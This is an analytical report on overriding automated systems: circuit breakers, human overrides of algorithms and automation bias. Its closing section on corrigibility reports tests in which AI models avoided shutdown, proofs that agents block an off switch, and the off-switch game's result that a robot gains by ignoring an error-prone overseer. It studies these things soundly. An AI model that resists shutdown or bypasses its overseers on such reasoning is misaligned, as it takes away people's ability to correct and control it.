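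That evening the regulator suspended the mechanism, saying that it had amplified volatility. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, reports that some observers thought the thresholds were too low. The same rule would have suspended trading 20 times during the previous summer. BOFIT also mentions other possible reasons for the selling, including the approaching end of a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders, so the circuit breaker may not have been the only cause.

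American exchanges had made a similar mistake in 1997, when their thresholds were set in points on the Dow rather than as percentages. A 250-point fall was about 12% in 1988 but only about 3% by October 1997, because the index had risen. The exchanges had raised the threshold to 350 points that January, but it still tripped on 27 October after a fall of 4.54%. Trading resumed after half an hour and prices kept falling. 24 minutes later, the fall reached about 7% and triggered a second threshold, which closed the market for the day.

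SEC staff found that the market had fallen by as much as 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945. They saw little evidence that buyers had disappeared, the hazard a halt is supposed to address. They thought the small gap between the two thresholds may have added to the selling. The exchanges moved the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30% in 1998. Eighteen years later, China's regulator chose two thresholds as close together as the original two.

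### Four halts in March 2020

The 7% halt in its present form tripped for the first time as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. It tripped four times in eight trading days:

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point after the halt | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

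The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group compared trading on these days with January 2020 and with other volatile days that spring. Trading in all of the more than 9,000 listed securities stopped on time, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Price quotations fluctuated more than usual on the halt days, but soon settled to the level of the other volatile days. The working group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm, and recommended keeping the thresholds.

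The finding that the halt mechanism worked is solid, but it is less certain that the halts calmed the market. Volatility often subsides after an extreme moment even without a halt, and the review had no comparable market where trading continued. The working group consisted of exchange representatives and advisers from large trading and investment firms, who were judging rules that they or their colleagues operated.

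It is also hard to know whether these halts were false trips, because the size of a fall is only an indirect measure of the hazard, which is that sellers can find no buyers at any sensible price. Prices had a good reason to fall, since a pandemic was closing the economy. The halt on 16 March came one second after the opening, before most S&P 500 shares had traded, and investors had already had the night to think. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, asked in an account by MIT Sloan whether the market needed to be stopped so often during such a major shock.

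The halts also relied partly on people. Each time, the NYSE opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index had fallen 7%. CME did not receive the automatic message, so its staff listened for the announcement and stopped futures trading by hand, about a minute late. Roughly 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. CME let those trades stand, but the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts.

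### Do thresholds attract prices?

The threshold for a trading halt may make the fall it is meant to stop more likely. Traders who fear they will soon be unable to sell have a reason to sell now, which pushes prices closer to the threshold and makes other traders more anxious. Economists call this the magnet effect. It is an example of the Lucas critique, since patterns in prices measured before a halt is introduced may not hold once traders know about it.

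The incentive depends on how long the market would stay closed. Let q be the chance that prices reach the threshold, K the cost of being unable to sell during the closure, and x the loss a trader accepts by selling in a hurry. Selling now is worthwhile if:

x < qK

If x is 1% of the value of the shares and K is 3% for a closure lasting the rest of the day, the trader sells once q, the probability of a halt, exceeds one third. If the closure lasts 15 minutes and K is only 0.2%, rushing to sell never pays, even when the halt is certain. With these invented figures, only the day-long closure draws prices towards the level that triggers it. This fits Bloomberg's account of China, where investors hurried to sell after the 5% halt because the next one would lock them in for the day.

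Chen and his colleagues reached a more general result in "The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers". They built a mathematical model of investors trading a share over time and compared the results with and without a circuit breaker, keeping everything else the same to isolate its effect. The circuit breaker generally lowered the share price and raised volatility, which made prices more likely to reach the threshold. But the results of such models depend on why their investors trade. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy points out that models in which some traders know more than others are more favourable to circuit breakers, because a pause gives less informed traders time to find out what is happening.

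Studies of actual trading in March 2020 disagree. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, examined detailed records of trades and quotations around the four halts. It found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before a halt, rather than rush to sell, and that prices became more informative afterwards. The Golub Center observed that, on the same days, price declines seemed to speed up as they neared 7%. This does not prove a magnet effect, because a study limited to days when prices fell 7% will find prices falling fast.

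In the exchanges' review, the working group saw no sign that either threshold was pulling prices towards it, because the index fell further after every halt without settling at 7% or reaching 13%. This is reasonable evidence about the 13% threshold. It is much weaker evidence about whether people hurried to sell before the index reached 7%, because it covers only what happened afterwards.

A better test would compare days when the market fell 6% and a halt was set to trigger at 7% with similar days when no halt was set, but there are too few such days. The S&P 500 has fallen 7% within a day only 16 times since 1962. Between the introduction of the price bands and the 2021 review, it fell 6% on five days, all in March 2020, and went on to fall 7% on four of them. In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC had proposed raising the threshold back to 10%, partly because of China's experience with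 halts. The one member who also served on the working group changed his mind after March 2020, though four halts are not much evidence.

### South Korea in 2026

South Korea has recently had many more cases. Its exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when the Korea Composite Stock Price Index (KOSPI) stays at least 8% below the previous close for one minute. Traders can cancel orders during the halt but not place new ones, and a ten-minute auction follows (UA.News, *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%*, 2026). There are further thresholds at 15% and 20%. When index futures have fallen 5%, a milder measure called the "sidecar" suspends only computerised program trading for five minutes (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026).

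By 26 June 2026, the KOSPI had been halted 11 times in its history, five of them that year (Herald Business, *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone*, 2026). The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported a halt on 28 July. Another followed the next day, the eighth of the year by The Korea Times' count. Investors were selling technology shares because they doubted that heavy spending on artificial intelligence (AI) would pay off.

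On 6 November the KOSPI was down 8.52% when trading stopped at 9:03 a.m., three minutes after the opening. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean market hit by 'Black Friday' as Kospi plunges below 5,000* (2026) calls this the eleventh halt of the year, while The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) calls it the tenth. The index was down 8.7% at its lowest and closed down 6.02%, according to International Business Times' *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*. The decline also eased after a halt on 9 March, according to Financial News' *KOSPI Falls 6% but Trims Losses After Circuit Breaker* (2026).

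The halts may have steadied trading within the day, although the government's emergency meeting on 6 November could also have encouraged buyers. The halts did not stop the longer decline, because a pause gives investors time to reconsider but no reason to think that chipmakers are worth more. By late November the KOSPI was nearly 48% below its June record.

The KOSPI also shows how much halts depend on the measure that triggers them. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make up more than half of the index. If two companies with half the weight lose 12% while everything else loses 4%, the index falls by 8% and trading stops in hundreds of companies whose losses were not unusual. In the United States, the exchanges' working group preferred the S&P 500 to the Dow partly because it covers more companies and industries. The group also preferred an index to any single fund or futures contract, because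 a temporary shortage of buyers could distort the price of a single product.

### Cancelling a morning's trades in nickel

On 8 March 2022, managers at the London Metal Exchange (LME), the main market for industrial metals, suspended nickel trading and then cancelled all the nickel trades made that day. Unlike an automatic halt, the cancellation was the managers' own decision. The price of nickel had more than doubled in a few hours to over $100,000 a tonne, as companies that had bet on a fall, most prominently the Chinese producer Tsingshan, faced huge losses.

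The LME argued that the price no longer reflected the market for nickel. It also argued that if the trades stood, its members would have to find billions of dollars in extra collateral at once, and several might default. The hedge fund Elliott Associates and the trading firm Jane Street, which had sold nickel at the high prices, sued for about $470 million in lost profits. The High Court in London dismissed their claims in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal agreed in October 2024. The judges ruled that the exchange had the power to cancel the trades and had used it lawfully, but they did not have to decide whether cancelling them was the best response.

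The LME did have automatic price bands. In March 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the exchange £9.2 million for inadequate controls, after finding that relatively junior staff on duty overnight had suspended the bands while the price was rising. The bands might have slowed the rise if staff had left them in place. A few hours later, managers had to make a much larger intervention.

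### Rules and discretion compared

People made important choices even in the episodes with automatic halts:

| Episode | What happened automatically | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| United States, May 2010 | Five-second pause in one futures contract | Which mistaken trades to cancel |
| United States, August 2015 | 1,278 pauses in single securities | When to open many NYSE shares |
| China, January 2016 | Halts at 5% and 7% on two days | To suspend the mechanism |
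| United States, March 2020 | Four 15-minute halts | When to stop futures, and whether late trades should stand |
| South Korea, 2026 | Ten or eleven 20-minute halts | What support to offer the market |
| London, March 2022 | Price bands, until staff suspended them | To stop trading and cancel the day's trades |

Automatic halts are much more predictable. Any US trader can work out where the 7% level will be before the market opens, while the people who sold nickel on 8 March could not know that their trades would be cancelled. But predictability also allows traders to rush to sell before a halt. South Korea has tried leaving traders uncertain about the timing of intervention. *Korea's $8.1 bil. market stabilization fund may fall short of stemming rout* (Lee, 2026) reports that financial institutions began paying into a 10.76 trillion won ($8.1 billion) fund to buy shares in late November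 2026, and that the authorities did not specify when it would buy.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *The Kospi is hemorrhaging. Can Korea's rescue fund stop the bleeding?* reports that the KOSPI rose 6.21% on the day the fund was announced. Earlier funds of this kind give less reason for confidence. The one set up in 1990 bought more than 4 trillion won of shares by the end of 1992, yet the market took nearly two years to recover. After the funds of 2003 and 2008, the market rose by about 40% and more than 50% respectively, but a researcher at the Korea Capital Market Institute attributes those recoveries to the easing of the underlying crises. Discretionary intervention is as hard to evaluate as a fixed threshold because nobody can observe how the market would have behaved without it.

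The automatic systems were also faster. Share trading in March 2020 stopped almost as soon as the index had fallen 7%, and the one step done by hand took a minute. In London, managers stopped trading only after the price had doubled. Their decision was harder, but the delay made it harder still, because each new trade added to the number they would have to honour or cancel.

Fairness depends more on what an intervention does than on who starts it. A halt stops everyone in a market at once and leaves completed trades in place, whereas the LME's cancellation took profits from sellers and spared buyers their losses. Automatic halts can still treat investors unequally. US funds that hold Korean shares may keep trading during a halt in Seoul, so investors in New York can sell when those in Seoul cannot.

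When a fall in an index triggers a trading halt automatically, nobody can lobby for a different decision at the time. The LME's managers, by contrast, had to decide while some of their own members faced ruin, and any decision would have looked like a favour to one side. Fixed thresholds shift this pressure to the years between crises, when exchanges, trading firms and regulators argue over where to set them. The US thresholds have moved from about 12% to 4.5%, then to 10% and then to 7%, each time in response to events.

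The US market-wide halt is the strongest counterexample so far to the claim that nobody can fully automate override decisions in systems with many people. A fixed rule stopped a market with millions of investors four times in ten days and did no obvious harm. This worked because the decision was so limited. Nobody needs to know why prices are falling or what they should be to pause trading for 15 minutes, and buyers and sellers can work that out when trading resumes. Cancelling a trade is different because it requires deciding that the price was wrong, which a 7% threshold cannot determine.

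## Do people who can override a system do it well?

People can improve on a fixed rule when they know a decisive fact that it leaves out. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in the 1950s, while comparing clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, subject and introversion to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then mentions that he has just broken his leg, anyone sensible would ignore the formula. It takes no account of broken legs because they are so rare that the data behind it may not include any.

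Meehl had found that simple formulas usually predicted at least as well as experienced clinicians, and he worried that clinicians allowed to override a formula would too often think they had found an exception like the broken leg. A broken leg is an unusually good reason for an override because anyone can check it and its effect on a trip to the cinema is obvious, whereas neither is true of a recruiter's feeling that an applicant seems keen.

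### How often an override has to be right

Take a decision with two options, such as releasing or detaining a defendant, and assume that both kinds of mistake cost the same. Each override then turns a right answer into a wrong one, or a wrong answer into a right one. Let a be the share of cases the formula gets right and o the share a person overrides. Let r be the share of those overridden cases in which the formula was right. Then:

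accuracy with overrides = a + o(1 − 2r)

Overrides help only if r is below one half, so the person has to find cases in which the formula is wrong more often than right. This is hard when the formula is good. A formula that is right 90% of the time makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Someone who overrides 180 of those cases at random will change 162 right answers to wrong ones and correct 18 mistakes, which reduces accuracy to 75.6%. To break even with 180 overrides, the person would have to catch 90 of the formula's 100 mistakes. Someone who overrides five cases must be right in at least three of them to improve accuracy. As with automatic trips, the threshold changes if one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

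### Recruiters who overrule a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (*Discretion in Hiring*, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, because workers spent their first weeks in paid training and half of those who left did so within 99 days. Recruits stayed about 25% longer after the firms introduced the test.

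The study covers 445 managers who hired about 91,000 people after testing began. An exception occurs each time a manager hires someone with a lower rating over an applicant with a higher one who goes without a job. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs. If the manager hires one of each, the yellow recruit was hired ahead of two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, the maximum, so the manager's exception rate is 2/6, or 33%. The average rate was 22%.

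Recruits stayed 6–7% less time when their manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above average. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information that the test did not capture, those who made more exceptions should instead have hired better workers.

One objection is that a manager may have faced unusually weak green applicants. Hoffman and colleagues checked this by looking at applicants whom a manager passed over but hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed in the job about 4% longer than the yellow, a difference that could be due to chance. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12% longer. Recruits hired as exceptions did not seem to be more productive either, although the firms had output figures for only about a quarter of recruits.

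The data do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where a green applicant turned the job down. The results held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at groups with enough greens to fill every vacancy, where refusals are less likely to explain an exception. They also caution that managers' judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs, where the work is more complex.

### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

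Bail judges decide whether defendants go home before their trials. In one large mid-Atlantic US city, the law requires them to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. This gives researchers a clear measure of a good decision. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 of the city's judges handled between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant a risk score and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

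Angelova and colleagues compared misconduct under each judge's decisions and the algorithm's at the same release rate, because a simple count would favour strict judges, who release only the safest defendants. If a judge released 80 defendants out of 100, the researchers compared them with the 80 whom the algorithm rated least risky. The judge had jailed some of those 80, so the researchers could not observe how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so more lenient judges had released similar people, and the researchers used those people's behaviour to estimate the missing outcomes.

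On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% of all the judges could have done better by tossing a coin. The 10% who beat the algorithm, about six judges, did so on both accuracy and fairness.

These judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. The study is therefore strong evidence against quick overrides based on paperwork, but weaker evidence about overseers who have time to ask questions.

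### Merchants and new products

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran a field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining ones.

The most likely reason is that a tool based on past sales has little data to use when a product is new. The sales records for a brake pad that has sold steadily for years probably contain most of what a merchant knows about it. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests that merchants might choose which products to stock and leave the algorithm to distribute them among shops.

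### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to test whether people notice when a machine is wrong. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that the software had been miscalculating some inputs, for instance by recording a family's history as zero. As a result, some families' scores were too high or too low.

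*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. They were usually right to investigate the underestimated cases, since social workers who visited the families offered services in more than half of them, compared with 15% of the others.

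Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that had the mandatory label by mistake, somewhat less than the 66% they investigated among all cases with the label. Some investigations of the mistakenly labelled cases may have been justified, because the corrected score is also only a prediction.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers caught errors because they could listen to the caller and look up the family's records themselves. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. A reviewer who saw only the score could not have discovered that it was wrong.

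### People with machines, and machines alone

Two recent randomised trials suggest that scores like these can protect children. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave child-protection workers an algorithm to help them decide, with a sample of 4,681. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 29% lower when workers had the algorithm than when they decided without it. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a risk score, they directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer reports of maltreatment followed.

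Both results compare people who had an algorithm with people who did not, and they are good evidence that the algorithm improved people's decisions. They do not show whether people with the algorithm decide better than the algorithm would alone, which is necessary for an override to be worth having.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone made both comparisons in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) by combining the results of more than 100 experiments. They did the same for generative AI, which produces text and other content, in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). That paper covers 420 papers. Both use Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread within the groups. Researchers conventionally call 0.5 medium-sized.

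| Performance of people with AI | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Compared with people alone or AI alone, whichever was better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In the 2024 review, people and AI working together did better than either alone when people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If this pattern holds, then as machines improve, a person's overrides will help in fewer tasks.

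The second row of the table is a demanding test, because organisations seldom know in advance whether their staff or their software will do better. Choosing the higher score afterwards also slightly biases the result against the combination, because in a small experiment that score may be partly luck. In the 2026 review, this comparison rests on only 171 of 1,955 results, and AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers with little human checking. The tasks also vary widely, and many have little in common with stopping a dangerous system. Still, the reviews show that adding a person to a good machine may not improve it. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task.

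### What separates good overrides from bad ones

The successful bail judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on the measures it used. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more accurate judges said they gave much more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate ones said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

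The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. Extra information therefore helps an overseer only if they know which of it matters.

The two groups had spent similar numbers of years on the job. One reason experience did not separate them may be poor feedback. A judge who detains a harmless defendant never finds out that the defendant would not have committed a crime if released. The recruiters whom Hoffman and colleagues studied did not generally supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to discover that the people they hired as exceptions were leaving early. Merchants get some feedback from sales figures.

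Public criticism is a poor substitute for feedback. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Elections seem to have made the judges more cautious but not more accurate.

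Blame can also affect judges' decisions in the other direction. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation can change the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice is partly protected from blame if the person commits a crime, while a judge who overrides advice to detain has no such protection. Overseers may therefore fail to override a recommendation they believe is wrong.

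People have an advantage over a machine when its data do not cover the case, as with a new car part or a database that suddenly returns zeros, but only if they notice that the situation is new. DuPont's operators in La Porte did not notice, and mistook a new danger for a familiar nuisance.

### The ironies of automation

Judges and recruiters make decisions every week, while the operator of an automated plant may go years without having to intervene. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" explains why these rare interventions are difficult. Designers automate a process because they consider operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, which tend to be the hardest.

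The first difficulty is noticing that something is wrong. Even a motivated person loses concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.

Skill also fades without practice. An expert who has spent years watching a machine control a process may be clumsy when taking over and overcorrect, making the process swing back and forth. Operators usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than usual despite being out of practice.

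Knowledge of the current situation also takes time to build up. Bainbridge described operators of manually controlled plants who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shifts to get a feel for what the process was doing. Researchers now call this knowledge situation awareness, which includes perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. An operator summoned by an alarm in an emergency has to acquire all of this at once, while the situation keeps changing.

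If a computer decides faster than a person can, or considers more variables, the person cannot verify each decision in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. This may be enough to catch a slow fault that leaves visible signs, but not one that looks normal until the last few seconds.

Bainbridge also noticed that the first generation of automated plants relied on operators who had learned their skills by running older plants by hand, experience their successors would never have. Allegheny County may face the same problem, because the hotline workers who caught the faulty scores had previously screened calls without any scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would do as well. If not, a trial in the first year of a new system could make human oversight look better than it will be ten years later.

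The more reliable a system is, therefore, the more an organisation has to spend on practice for the people who supervise it. If an employer automated the work to save money, this spending reduces the saving.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a pilot might rely on a warning light and not check the instruments. It also leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a mistaken recommendation. A doctor might order an invasive test because a program suggested it, even though the patient's notes show it is unnecessary.

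The bias is hard to avoid because relying on a machine is often reasonable. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 decisions a day and the machine makes one mistake in every 1,000. The reviewer will see about one mistake every 20 working days, and must check the other 999 decisions just as carefully to find it. A reviewer who approved everything without checking would be right 99.9% of the time. A person who has to approve an AI agent's actions one after another faces the same temptation to stop checking.

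Research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias worse, while having to account for one's decisions reduces it. The research also describes the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a good algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Studies have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. The evidence on overrides fits this pattern fairly well, since bail judges, who forecast behaviour, rejected more than half of the algorithm's recommendations to detain.

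An organisation can therefore judge its overseers only by finding out what happened in the cases they overrode and in a sample of those they did not. The override rate is not enough, because a rate near zero may mean that the machine is excellent or that nobody is checking it, and a high rate may mean that people are catching errors or adding their own.

### Landings that pilots should have abandoned

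People sometimes do not use a stop even when a rule tells them to. Airlines set limits on speed, rate of descent and other aspects of a safe landing approach. If an aircraft is outside these limits below a certain height, the approach is "unstable" and the pilots are supposed to go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away for another attempt.

Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reports that about 4% of approaches are unstable. Pilots continue most of these to landing and go around in only about 3% of them. The Foundation commissioned Blajev and Curtis's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) to find out why compliance was so poor.

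Most of those 388 approaches end safely, so pilots may learn from experience that continuing works. A go-around also uses extra fuel and time, and is demanding to fly. The rare failures are serious, though one could argue that the limits are too strict and that pilots are sensibly treating a rule as a standard. An earlier Foundation study of 16 years of accidents in which aircraft ran off the runway found that a go-around could have prevented 83% of them.

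Pilots who continue an unstable approach may also be worse judges of the risk than those who go around. FlightGlobal reports that, in the Foundation's research, crews who continued scored lower than crews who went around on all nine measures of situation awareness, and had talked much less about possible threats. The measures relied on pilots' memories, which may be imperfect. If the finding is right, the crews who most need to go around are the least likely to recognise it. The designers of Auto GCAS stopped relying on warnings because of the same problem.

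### The escalator at Davis station

The riders who passed a man trapped in an escalator at Davis station in February 2026 had no training and no rule to follow, but stopping the escalator was much simpler. Atlanta Black Star's *'He Was Somebody'* (2026) reports that the 40-year-old man fell at 4:58 a.m. Security video shows that one passer-by stopped to look at him before walking away, and that a group of people pulled at his legs. The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, said the escalator had no technical fault and that anyone could have stopped it, according to Noticias Caracol's *Hombre perdió la vida luego de quedar atrapado en escalera eléctrica*.

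Indifference, which many people who commented on the video blamed, may explain some of the riders' behaviour, but the people who pulled at the man's legs were trying to help. They may not have known about the button, or may not have realised that the moving steps were hurting him. Someone who comes across a man lying at the bottom of an escalator before dawn may also assume he is drunk or asleep. People had to detect the problem and diagnose it before they could decide to press the button, and a sign that says STOP helps only with that decision.

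The MBTA later announced a campaign to teach riders where the buttons are, according to Particle.news' *MBTA Launches PSA Campaign After Fatal Davis Square Escalator Entrapment*. On 31 July another person fell at the station when clothing caught in an escalator. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that this time the rider just ahead pressed the button, and the person escaped with a hand injury. One case cannot show that publicity made the difference. The rider was also right beside the accident as it happened, and so had much less to work out.

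### Do laws that require human oversight protect anyone?

In a study published in 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He found that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies require. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by giving a false sense of security. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output, and then blame that official when something goes wrong.

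Governments have continued to write such policies. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) observes that human review is becoming the default safeguard in American rules on government AI, in the White House's national framework and in new state legislation. Like Green, he doubts that a reviewer is enough to keep an agency accountable.

Allegheny County offers the best evidence against the broad form of Green's claim. Its hotline workers noticed many of the faulty scores and acted on what they noticed, even when they needed a supervisor's permission. But they had their own sources of information and experience of deciding without the algorithm, and a law that only requires "human review" does not guarantee that reviewers will have either.

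The bail study supports Green's view of the average overseer, but not of every overseer. If some judges consistently improve on an algorithm, a court could let them override it and restrict the rest, but it would first have to identify them. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge, assigned almost at random. No control-room operator will ever handle 600 emergencies, so an employer cannot identify the good operators in the same way.

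Another reply to Green is that a reviewer can be useful without forecasting better than the machine. A person who disputes a Robodebt notice can produce payslips that the computer never had. This is the broken-leg case again, except that the person affected supplies the missing fact. An official must be willing to listen and have the authority to accept the evidence and change the result. Michigan's collections staff had no power to change results.

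Green's evidence is also mostly about people who review individual decisions, whereas an overseer may have to decide whether a whole system should keep running. To stop MiDAS's automatic fraud findings, the director of Michigan's agency needed to know only that the software was finding fraud too often. She did not need to judge any claim more accurately than it did.

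## What does alignment theory say about who should hold the off switch?

MiDAS had no way to resist the order that stopped it. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, also have to consider systems that could resist. They call an AI system corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction or shutdown by those entitled to order it.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) starts from four requirements for corrigibility that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. A corrigible system must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report the fault. When it modifies itself or creates other systems, it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, because switching off the original does little good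 if its copies keep running.

These requirements assume that the programmers hold the switch. A user, a regulator or someone the system harms might also have a claim to it.

### Why a machine might avoid being stopped

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sums up the worry as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine built to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, even if it has no fear of death, because it cannot fetch anything once it is off. When theorists say that such a machine "prefers" an option, they mean that the option scores best on the machine's objective.

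In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents satisfying some innocuous-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. For example, suppose an agent values finished work at 10 and being shut down at 0, and there is a 30% chance that someone will press the button. Leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average. If blocking it uses up resources worth 1, blocking is worth 9, so the agent blocks it. If being shut down were worth 20, the agent would press the button itself.

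One early remedy, utility indifference, compensates the agent for being shut down. If the agent gets a utility of 10 whether it is shut down or keeps running, and blocking the button uses up 1, it has no reason to block the button. But it has no reason to repair a broken button either, since that would also take effort and gain it nothing. Carey and Everitt add that such an agent need not make sure it receives the right instruction, and may create other systems that do not accept shutdown.

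*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) questions whether arguments of this kind establish a risk of catastrophe. Staying on may serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes, so the conclusion depends on what the goals are and how the agent weighs them. The paper also reviews a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 AI models a list of maths problems and, partway through, told them that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88–95% of the time. When a prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

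Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to shut down, so confusion about conflicting instructions probably caused some of it. The tests used a single harmless task and models from 2025, so they are weak evidence about more capable systems with more at stake.

Training may also make a system accept shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding a system for deferring and penalising it for avoiding shutdown could make its corrigibility stable. It is less clear whether that corrigibility would last in situations unlike those in training.

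### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is trying to benefit a person but is uncertain what would benefit her. The robot has one possible action and three choices. It can act at once, bypassing her oversight. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

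Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and only she knows which. If the robot acts at once, the average result is:

value of acting = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

A perfect overseer would allow the good action and stop the bad one:

value of deferring = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is worth 4 more because the robot benefits from what the overseer knows. Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She stops some good actions and allows some bad ones, so:

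value of deferring = 0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 10 = 6 − 10e

The robot does better by deferring than by acting as long as e, the overseer's error rate, is below 0.4. An overseer who decides by tossing a coin has an e of 0.5, which makes deferring worth only 1, so the robot does better by ignoring her.

More generally, if the stakes are equal and the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, deferring is better when:

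e < 1 − p

The overseer must be wrong less often than the robot would be if it went ahead without her. When p is 0.99, she must be wrong less than 1% of the time. The same comparison applies when recruiters and bail judges decide whether to overrule an algorithm, except that here the machine decides whether to let a person overrule it.

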